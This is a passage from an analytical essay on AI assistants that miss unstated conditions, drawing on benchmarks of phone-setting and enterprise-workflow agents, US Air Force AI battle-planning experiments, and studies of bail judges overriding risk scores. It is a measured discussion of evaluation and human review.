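More reasoning time made little difference. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested six models with and without it, and the changes in pass rate ranged from a 3.4-point drop for GPT-5 to a 1.5-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5, well within the margins of error. They suggest that the models may have second-guessed good first intuitions. A simpler possible explanation is that an assistant can't learn what a setting is just by thinking for longer if it hasn't read the setting, although more thinking could have led it to do so.

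Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 attempts that met some of the criteria but not all, and found three common patterns.

One mistake was acting without checking the surrounding conditions. When a user asked for captions during a lecture, most assistants turned them on in the iPhone's settings, but the phone was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the lecture was playing and turned on the captions there. Assistants missed this kind of connection in 73% of the scenarios that involved one.

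Another error was changing one setting but not the others it depends on. For example, a user at a theatre rehearsal wants their phone to flash when a call comes in. The phone is in silent mode, where the flash works only if a second setting is also on. Assistants that turned on only the flash left the user with no alert.

The last error was leaving temporary changes in place. In one example, a user asked for reduced motion on the screen while editing a video, and the calendar showed that the session would end in two hours. Assistants turned on the setting but did not arrange to turn it off. They made no such arrangement in 64% of the requests that implied a time limit. To avoid this error, an assistant had to realise that the request was temporary as well as check the calendar.

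The 48.3% comes from scenarios selected to be difficult, so it doesn't estimate how often assistants succeed in ordinary use. A language model drafted the scenarios, and when an assistant passed one, the drafting model made it harder and tried again. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one passed it completely, which showed that it was possible to pass. A request to set a timer would probably have been excluded as too easy.

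The assistants could not ask questions. That is realistic for a task running in the background, but a user with an unusual balance setting might have welcomed a question. Some scenarios also required specialist knowledge, as Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge. For example, an assistant had to know that live captions did not support Swahili and then choose British English for a phone in Kenya. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter both work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in showing that models need better training data. The pass rate does not measure selectivity, because the scenarios do not come in matched pairs.

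### Allowed actions with hidden effects

Turning on mono audio paused the podcast, a small and easily noticed side effect. A company's computer system can produce much longer chains of side effects. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on ServiceNow, a platform for managing equipment, user accounts and support requests. Their version had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows that change records automatically when certain conditions hold.

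In one of their examples, with numbers added for illustration, an assistant has to give an employee two laptops, D and E. Company policy forbids giving anyone equipment that requires a higher security clearance than they have. The employee has level 3 clearance, which both laptops require, and already has three devices.

1. The assistant assigns laptop D. The policy allows this, and the system reports success.
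2. The employee now has more than three devices, so a hidden rule lowers her clearance to level 2.
3. The change in clearance triggers another hidden rule, which takes away any equipment above her new level, including laptop D.
4. The assistant assigns laptop E. This breaks the policy, but the system reports success again.

The assistant knew the policy but not how the system would react, so this is a case of the ramification problem. Whoever programmed the two rules knew about them, but the replies the assistant received included nothing about them.

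Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks of this kind, which took 13 actions on average. In one condition, the models received only the system's ordinary replies. In the other, they also received a log of every relevant change in the database, including changes made by hidden rules.

| Model | Completed, ordinary replies | Completed without breaking a constraint | Completed, with change log | Completed without breaking a constraint |
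|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, Gemini 3 Pro completed 19 of the 50 tasks but broke a constraint in 16 of them. A manager who checked only whether the work was finished would have counted all 19 as successes. The log helped every model, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best with it, broke a constraint in almost half of the tasks it completed.

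More information also means more to sort through, as it did for Dennett's R1D1. In one example, a single update to a support request produced a log of 88 changes. Gupta and colleagues note that real companies often can't provide such logs, because they are expensive and may require special access. A simpler precaution would be to look up the employee's clearance again before assigning laptop E. The assistant could probably have done this, since it had tools for searching the database, but it would have needed a reason to check whether the clearance had changed.

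The percentages come from a small and deliberately difficult test. Its 50 tasks were five variations on each of ten templates, all designed to trigger hidden rules. Each task counts for 2% of the score. Gupta and colleagues at Skyfall AI also told the models to follow the steps in the order given. If that order made breaking a rule unavoidable, the correct response was to report that the task was impossible. The prompt asked for such reports, but no model correctly identified an impossible task.

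### Requests from a map service

People who design tests may imagine needs that users don't have. To reduce this risk, Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 500 cases for *MapSatisfyBench* from the anonymised records of a real map service. They inferred each person's needs from what that person did before and after a request, and kept only the unstated needs supported by evidence available before the assistant had to answer.

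For instance, someone who has just arrived by train looks up a hospital near the station and asks how to get there. Driving directions would answer the question but are no use without a car, and the assistant can infer from the person's earlier activity that they don't have one.

The 12 models did well on users' stated needs. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.3 had the highest score for stated needs, at 0.93 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for unstated needs, at 0.72. The user's profile was the most common source of evidence about unstated needs, but the models rarely opened it. They also took more turns than human experts considered reasonable. Bai and colleagues conclude that the assistants tend to ask the user for information they could have looked up.

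Extended reasoning helped all three models that Bai and colleagues tried it on, unlike in the iPhone scenarios. The two results may be compatible, because much of the evidence about a map user was already in the conversation for the models to reason about, whereas the iPhone assistants had to open each setting first.

These cases are closer to ordinary use than the iPhone scenarios, but a person's later behaviour is imperfect evidence of what they wanted. Someone who took the bus may have wanted a taxi but failed to find one. GPT-5.3 also simulated the users and graded the answers, including its own. Several of the researchers work for Amap, Alibaba's map service.

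### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an unstated condition applies with probability *p*, ignoring it would cause a loss *L*, and asking the user would cause a loss *c* in time and annoyance. Acting without asking then causes an average loss of *pL*. If the user's answer is correct and prevents *L*, asking causes a loss of only *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when *pL* is greater than *c*.

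Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and there is a 5% chance that the user still needs one of them and has no other copy. If losing that document counts as 100 units of harm and being asked a question counts as 1, the expected harm of deleting without asking is 0.05 × 100 = 5. That is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. The question would be worth asking at any probability above 1%.

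Checking is often less inconvenient than asking the user. Suppose asking counts as 1 unit of inconvenience, while checking the backups counts as 0.1 and settles the matter four times out of five. If the assistant checks first and asks only when that fails, the average inconvenience is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 units, compared with 1 for asking straight away.

If users click "yes" without reading the question nine times out of ten, asking prevents only a tenth of the expected loss. That saves 0.5, which is less than the 1 lost by asking, so asking is no longer worthwhile. An assistant that asks about everything may lead people to answer this way, which makes its important questions less useful too.

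The rule also has a larger problem when the assistant has never considered that a file might lack a backup. It then has no estimate of *p* and acts as if *p* were zero, however valuable the file is. McCarthy saw the same problem in using probabilities for the rowboat.

A designer can partly avoid this by estimating the risk of an action instead of the risk of each condition. If users regret 2% of deletions for any reason, *pL* is 2, and the assistant should ask before deleting anything. However, this estimate does not identify what the assistant should ask about. Showing the user a list of the files might prompt an objection, as the finished routes did in Louisville, but file names would not show which files have no backup.

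The assistant can also reduce *L*. If it moves the files to a folder from which the user can recover them for 30 days, the loss might fall from 100 to 3. At a 5% risk, *pL* is then 0.15, and the assistant does not need to ask. But the files still take up the space the user wanted to free, and other mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, may not be recoverable.

### Whether assistants ask useful questions

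A question helps only if it is about the missing condition. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with 100 office tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each user has 20 sessions with the assistant, and later tasks may depend on preferences or files from earlier ones. For each unstated need, the test records whether the assistant met it unprompted, asked a question about it, or left the user to bring it up.

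GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models. For 67.0% of the unstated needs, it either met the need or asked about it, so users had to bring up about a third themselves. With Kimi K2.5, they had to bring up more than half.

This difference was largely hidden in the finished work. Kimi K2.5 met 61.6% of the requirements for the final results, close to GPT-5.4's 65.6%, because its users eventually supplied whatever it had failed to ask for. The gap between finished work and unstated needs was especially large when a legal case had to be handed over to someone else. The assistants met 84.1% of the requirements for the final documents, but they met or asked about only 38.1% of the unstated needs. They could usually draft the document, but they often didn't mention missing materials or follow-up work until the user did.

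When the researchers removed related earlier sessions, three models' average score for unstated needs fell by 9.5 points, while the quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5. An assistant with access to past work can find the user's preferred file format there instead of asking.

The main score in *π-BENCH* gives equal credit for meeting a need and for asking about it, and does not penalise needless questions, so an assistant that asked about everything could in principle score very well. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus combined high scores with relatively short conversations, which is some evidence that they did not do this, but a single turn can contain several questions. The simulated users also answered every relevant question, whereas real users may not be available to answer.

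### Building the condition into the tool

When someone already knows that a condition matters, a designer can build a check for it into the tool that carries out the action, instead of relying on the assistant to discover it or ask about it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of an airline that forbids cancelling a flight that has already flown. If this rule appears only in the assistant's instructions, the assistant may cancel the flight by mistake. If the cancellation tool checks whether the flight has taken place, it can block the request every time.

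Hong and colleagues analysed the security and safety requirements in three existing tests of assistants and found that checks of this general kind could enforce 74% of them. Simple checks were enough for 95% of those. When the requirements appeared only in the instructions, assistants violated the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the checks prevented a large class of these violations, and the assistants completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked action gives the assistant clear feedback, so it can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

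This is a strong argument for checks wherever a company can write down its rules. But Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 tests of assistants' security and safety and found that 61% stated no requirements, leaving the assistants to follow common sense. Someone has to turn that common sense into specific rules before a tool can enforce it. For example, a deletion tool that checks for backups will protect a user's only copy of a file, but it will still delete a backed-up file that a court has ordered the user to keep.

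## Machine-written battle plans in US Air Force experiments

Once someone has written down the relevant conditions, software can apply them more reliably than people do. In September 2025 the US Air Force gave the same simulated battle problems to software and to military teams in Las Vegas. Evaluators judged 97% of the best system's plans workable, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. This is evidence against any simple claim that people catch the conditions machines miss.

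The experiment was the third that year in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and an Air Force software team built the planning tools. The human participants were American, Canadian and British, and most had trained in Air Force operations.

### What a course of action contains

A *course of action* is a proposed sequence of steps towards a commander's goal. One example, from the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, is moving aircraft to a different base. Another, from Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), is protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to a notice on BidNet Direct, a site that lists government contracts, the software starts from a main action and the unit that will perform it, then adds the supporting actions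 and works out where everyone should be afterwards.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said the systems considered risk, fuel, time constraints, routes and force packaging (deciding which units go together). A tool with these conditions encoded could reject a new base beyond an aircraft's fuel range, but it could not rule out one whose fire crew had left that morning unless someone had also supplied that fact.

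The software produced plans in under a minute and, by the official figures, was up to 90% faster than the human teams, who typically took about 19 minutes. Both sides had the same written brief. Ohlund said "the computer does not forget," but according to Breaking Defense, people often became overwhelmed by the new information and forgot or misremembered it. The human teams were therefore also planning with some conditions missing.

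People also overlook options they know exist. In the second DASH, held in July 2025, the software had to rank the available equipment for a task. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger says that when he wants sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. Software that works through a list of every service's equipment will evaluate the satellite whether or not he thinks of it.

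### The best system against tired people

The 97% is the score of one system out of seven, and the official account gives no figure for the others. The 48% describes typical human performance, so the comparison is between the best machine and the average team. If seven equally good systems each wrote 30 plans, and every plan had an 80% chance of passing, the highest of the seven scores would average about 90% by luck alone. An effect of this size can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a commander should still expect less than 97% from a typical tool, and probably from the winning one as well.

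Ohlund gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and given them one hour for problems that involved land, sea, space and cyberspace as well as air. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants were used to classified networks with real performance data, but the experiment used unclassified approximations. The organisers also wanted the participants under stress, which did not affect the software.

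Some of these conditions are fair, since a real battle would also put people under stress and the software had no experience of joint operations either. They suit a test of who plans better in an unfamiliar emergency, but they make the result a poor guide to how the same people would do in their own specialty with the systems they use every day.

### Twenty pages of conditions

Both sides received a brief of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent (a statement of what the commander wants to achieve) and spreadsheets of equipment performance. Someone had therefore already decided which facts about the situation were worth including, which is much of the work that the frame problem makes difficult.

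The company behind the best system did more of that work. Ohlund said it had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into input its software could use. The 97% therefore partly measures how well people prepared the brief for a computer. The human teams had the same pages but had to keep the contents in their heads.

An experiment like this tests how well each side remembers and combines stated conditions. It provides little evidence of how either would handle an unbriefed condition, such as a fire crew that has left, because neither side had to find one to do well. How much that matters depends on how often such conditions decide the outcome. Suppose the software gets 97% of plans right when the brief covers everything, and always fails when a problem depends on something the brief left out. If one problem in ten is of that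 kind, its success rate falls to 87%. It falls to about 48%, level with the human teams, only when half of all problems are of that kind, and that generously assumes that unbriefed conditions don't lower the human teams' success rate.

The software had a large margin over these teams. But if a rested team working in its own specialty produced workable plans 80% of the time, the software would fall behind once conditions missing from the brief decided about 18% of problems. The experiment measured neither the success rate of such a team nor the frequency of such problems, and both are needed to judge which side plans better in practice.

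A later DASH, in 2026, came somewhat closer to testing this. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a squadron commander describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fight, change in real time. That tests whether a planner can adapt to a new condition, but presumably someone still announces the new rule. To test for unbriefed conditions, the organisers could leave a decisive fact out of the brief and put it somewhere both sides can check, such as a maintenance log. They would also need matching problems in which the fact makes no difference, as in the paired test of language models.

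### Who decided that a plan was viable

*Viability* in these experiments is the share of proposed plans that evaluators accept as workable, or "viable and tactically valid" in the official phrase. Neither the DVIDS release nor Breaking Defense names the evaluators or gives their criteria. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force did the evaluating.

The closest thing to published criteria is the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part in the second DASH experiment. It states that the Air Force would assess the tools on decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, but does not define these terms. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official release by Henley, reports that the 711th Human Performance Wing, a military research unit, collected data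 on the operators' performance and workload in that experiment. The Wing's data collection does not establish who decided whether the plans passed or failed, in that experiment or the next.

How impressive the 97% figure is depends heavily on whether the evaluators marked the plans against the brief or drew on their own experience. If they used only the brief, a plan that ignored an unbriefed condition could still pass. The figure would be much more impressive if experienced officers asked themselves whether they would carry out the plan, because they could then have failed it for something nobody had written down.

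An earlier notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory gives some reason to suspect the first. It presents the model of decision-making behind the experiments as explaining the "comprehensive set" of information and decisions needed to manage a battle, which amounts to a closed-world assumption. It also derives measures of performance from that model. If the evaluators used those measures, the scoring left out any condition missing from the model, so the scores could not have revealed the omission.

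A pass also doesn't show how good a plan is. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or evaluators may have passed plans that still needed work. Checking whether plans are viable also doesn't reveal whether there was a much better plan that nobody proposed. The request for proposals included the question of how many decision opportunities people and software would miss, but the official account of the third DASH gives no figure.

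### Infrared sensors under cloud

Officers were more critical of the second DASH. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes. But he added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

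In the headline, such errors are "hallucinations", a word that usually means a model has made something up. The plan in Claude's example need not have contained any false statements. Even if the weapon existed, was available and was within range, the plan would still have failed because it did not take another condition into account. Ohlund's remark that his team saw no hallucinations in the third DASH therefore does not rule out missing conditions.

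Claude did not say whether the tools lacked weather data or had it but failed to connect it with the sensor. In the first case, adding a data source could fix the problem. In the second, the tools would need a rule about how clouds affect infrared sensors. They would resemble Dennett's robot, which had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Claude blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks. "You've got to make sure that all the right factors are included," he said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He expected later versions to take such factors into account.

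The third DASH did not show whether they could. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand through *white carding*, in which an organiser tells participants that something has happened, such as an airfield closing. Whoever wrote such a card had already worked out what the weather meant for the plan. A tool can respond to a closed airfield by avoiding it, without having to work out from a report of cloud which parts of the plan depend on a clear sky. The experiment that produced the 97% therefore largely left out weather, the one missing condition that Claude had described publicly in September.

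Ohlund gave a more favourable account of the second DASH than Claude did, telling DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were similar to people's. Both accounts can be true, because software that makes mistakes at the same rate as people but writes many more plans will also write many more bad ones.

### Reviewing thousands of proposals

During a one-hour run of the second DASH, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Ohlund said a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. He did not name the company. The table applies those rates, and the 97% from the third DASH, to 6,000 solutions.

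| Share that would work | Faulty proposals in 6,000 | Faulty proposals per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90 |
| 90% | 600 | 30 |
| 97% | 180 | 9 |

Nobody could read them all, because one person would have only 0.6 seconds for each. Spending a minute on each would take 100 hours. In Claude's smaller example, if officers spent all the time the software saved on checking its ten plans, they would have about a minute and a half per plan. That might be enough to notice the clouds, if they thought to check the sensor. But it is less than a third of the time people took to write each of their own plans, and the errors were subtle. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

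The tools ranked their proposals, so a reviewer could look at only the first few for each problem. With 20 problems in an hour, the reviewer has three minutes for each. This is sensible, but the ranking comes from the same model as the plans. If the model doesn't include cloud, a plan that needs a clear sky isn't ranked lower for it and may come first.

Looking further down the list may not help much either, because the same omission can affect many plans. One fault accounted for at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations from the company that needed one correction. If each plan had an independent 30% chance of being faulty, the first three would all be faulty less than 3% of the time. Plans that share an omission can easily fail together, so even a list of 300 may contain none that works.

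Shared faults are easier to repair. A reviewer who notices the problem once can reject every plan that relies on an infrared sensor that day, and a developer can then fix the tool. Reviewers are probably more likely to find such faults by examining a few plans that differ as much as possible than by reading down the list from the top.

The reviewer also has to know what a good plan looks like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's battle management programmes, argued for limiting AI to narrow uses at first so that people could judge by intuition whether the results looked right. The third DASH instead set problems that took people outside their specialties. An airman who has never worked with electronic warfare gains the most from a machine's plan for it but is among the least able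 to see what it omits. Reviewers do not always improve machine advice even in their own field.

Ohlund told Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*, that the experiments were partly meant to deal with information overload by having machines absorb more of what reaches decision-makers. Thousands of proposals could recreate the overload when someone has to choose among them. Five plans, with the assumptions behind each, would probably be more useful to a battle manager than 300, even if the longer list contained the best plan.

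### From experiments to operations in 2026

None of the tools in the third DASH was ready for operational use, Ohlund said in January 2026, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. In May, the Air Force linked three of the steps in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one kind of tool recommended possible actions, a second ranked the equipment for each, and a third built the courses of action around those matches. In a chain like this, a condition that the first tool does not account for can affect every later step. For example, if the first tool leaves out a possible action, the third cannot include it in a course of action.

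One captain said a task that had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour now took about a fifth or a sixth of that time. That leaves roughly ten minutes per task, including any checking. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, though early trends showed much faster decisions.

MASH had a good way of finding missing conditions. Airmen and members of the Space Force looked for limitations in the software's reasoning and reported them to developers sitting directly behind them. The laboratory's lead for the experiment said the plans improved markedly in the second week. Louisville's transport staff had nothing like this when they found mistakes in the bus routes. The arrangement works less well as a final test, because people who have spent a week helping to improve a tool are not neutral judges of it and may have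 become used to what it still leaves out.

The American military has meanwhile used other AI systems in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It also cites a figure of 5,000 in a single day. The DASH experiments tested courses of action rather than lists of targets, so their results are not evidence of how accurate these lists were.

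The totals do not show how long anyone spent on each proposal, but if a careful review took 30 minutes, 1,000 proposals a day would need 21 reviewers on duty at all times, and 5,000 would need 104. A command can hire more reviewers, work more slowly, check only a sample or spend less time on each proposal. The last two make it more likely that the person who approves a proposal never learns of a condition that someone on the staff knows about.

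Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer too readily to articulate, precisely detailed recommendations. They support wider adoption of AI, but argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate it has not kept up with its use and should be built up. In May the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff. Its strategy also requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. The 30-day rule is a particular problem for reviewers, who learn from experience what a system tends to leave out. A new model may handle clouds correctly but omit something that the old one always included.

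## Judges who override a risk score

The usual reason for having a person review a machine's proposals is that the person may have information the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula with a good record predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The formula has no weight for broken legs, and more data would hardly help, because so few people in the records would have broken a leg that week. The observer doesn't need that data, because a broken leg is easy to verify and keeps almost anyone at home, whatever their age or taste in films.

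Most of the facts that lead experts to depart from a formula are less clear than this. Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface to the same book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that at most 5% of 136 studies comparing experts' informal judgement with statistical prediction favoured the experts. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed what happens when clinicians see a formula's prediction and may depart from it. The clinicians found too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. The reviewers thought clinicians might beat the formula if they departed from it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

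### How many reversals a reviewer can afford

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no proposals. In 20 of them, a missing condition makes the proposal wrong. Of the other 980, 784 (80%) are right. A reviewer catches 16 of the 20, but also reverses 10% of the other 980 at random.

Those random reversals affect 98 proposals. They make about 78 right proposals wrong and about 20 wrong ones right, for a net loss of about 59 right decisions. The 16 good catches reduce the loss to about 43, leaving 741 right decisions, compared with the 784 a reviewer would have got by approving everything unread.

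If the reviewer reverses a share *r* of the 980 at random, the change in the number of right decisions is

16 − *r* × 980 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 16 − 588*r*.

Review therefore helps only if *r* is below about 2.7%, or fewer than 27 random reversals.

The original reviewer's selectivity is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the paired test of language models, but missing conditions are too rare here for that to be enough. The limit changes a good deal with the circumstances:

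| Situation | Random reversals must stay below |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.7% |
| The system is right in 95% of ordinary cases | 1.8% |
| The system is right in 60% of ordinary cases | 8.2% |
| 100 proposals have a missing condition, and the reviewer catches 80 | 14.8% |
| Overlooking a missing condition does ten times the harm of an ordinary error | 27.2% |

The last row gives the best reason to keep a reviewer who makes many mistakes. For example, somebody could die in the 20 cases, while the others could involve a few minutes' delay.

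When there are only two options and all errors are equally bad, review helps exactly when more than half of the reversals are right. In the example, about 36 of the reviewer's 114 reversals are right. An organisation could check this by following up a sample of overrides, provided it can find out what the right decision would have been.

### Bail decisions in one American city

Courts have relied on human review without that kind of check. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes cases in Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016 in which the state supreme courts allowed risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep discretion over how to use them. Evidence is needed to determine whether that discretion makes decisions more accurate.

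*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies judges who override a risk score when setting bail in a large mid-Atlantic city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial in 37,855 cases. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence.

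An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the riskiest 16% and release for the rest. Judges detained 12% of the people it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

The judge saw the score in a report that also contained facts the algorithm did not use, including a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and telephone number, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning about mental illness or a threat to a victim. If judges had any equivalent of the broken leg, a fact that justified overriding the score, it was probably among these.

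Judging overrides only by the amount of misconduct that follows would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who wants to release more people has to release riskier ones, even if she agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare her decisions with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores.

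A harder problem is that the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The study estimates this from the other judges, whom the court's shift system assigned to cases more or less at random. Here are the steps for the judge who releases 80%, with invented figures:

1. Take all the defendants in the city whose scores are among the lowest 80%. The algorithm would release every one of them.
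2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. Say that three judges released 80%, 90% and 95%, with misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5%.
3. Draw a line through these points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. It reaches 14%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the whole group.
4. Compare this with the first judge's actual rate. If 16% of the people she released went on to commit misconduct, her decisions were two points worse than the algorithm's.

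Random assignment matters because it makes the judges' caseloads comparable. Without it, the judge who released 95% might simply have had safer defendants.

### Worse than the algorithm, and perhaps worse than chance

The study estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year across the city. A more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95% of the judges.

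An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Random release would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7% at any release rate, because a random sample resembles the whole group. The rate among the people judges released was 15.9%. On these figures, releasing everybody would have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges' choices did.

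The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90% figure. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1.0 point, almost as large as the 1.2-point gap between it and 15.9%.

Both results also depend on the lines fitted to the judges' release and misconduct rates. Without any assumption about how the detained defendants would have behaved, and without using the random assignment, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the lines did not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants. When Angelova, Dobbie and Yang extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants, the share was still at least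 87%, which makes the main result fairly convincing for this city.

A judge could also seem to predict risk poorly because she had a different goal. If she releases a riskier defendant so that he can keep his job, she may still have predicted his behaviour accurately. The law did not allow judges to do this, and the results were similar when the study weighted offences by their cost to society or looked separately at groups by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. But none of those groupings identifies people who would lose a job or leave a child without care, so the study can't entirely rule out this explanation. If it is right, those judges went against the law in order to consider a condition it had left out.

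The setting also gave judges little chance to discover anything. They generally decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. A reviewer who had half an hour and could make phone calls might find more broken legs. The study is strong evidence against quickly reviewing a page of facts, which many organisations will be tempted to do.

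It also leaves open whether the score helped the judges, since they had it in every case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) developed methods for answering that question and applied them to preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

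To find out what set the better judges apart, they divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contained everyone else, so it may include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Compared with the algorithm, the stronger group as a whole reduced misconduct by 1.5 points, and the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

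The stronger judges did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the others. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the stronger group. The only personal characteristic that made a difference was a background in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, though the estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

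Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. The study trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the original algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the information they added from other sources was useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the court could have improved decisions by replacing these judges with the model.

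The difference therefore probably lies in how judges used facts the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with a charge of violence against an adult or a warning from the pretrial officer, both of which did predict misconduct. In a survey, they also gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

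Weaker judges also reacted to news that would feel highly relevant but had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. If a weaker judge handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, the judge's release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed after such cases.

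These explanations are more tentative than the main result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, calls the evidence about how the better judges select information suggestive, because the sample is small. The study also doesn't establish whether any particular override was right.

Part of the difficulty may be a lack of feedback. When Alibaba's packers usefully departed from the plan, they could see at once whether the items fitted. A judge who detains a harmless person never finds out, and when a released defendant commits a crime, the new case usually goes to a different judge.

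### Why averaging is a mistake

Someone who knows a relevant fact may still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and they gave their own about the same weight whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. This habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

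In an invented example of what goes wrong, a shop manager knows that a festival next door will add 40 sales, but the algorithm has no data on the festival. However, she underestimates ordinary demand by 20, while the algorithm predicts it correctly.

| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 80 | 120 |
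| Average of the two | 90 | 110 |
| Algorithm's prediction plus the festival | 100 | 140 |

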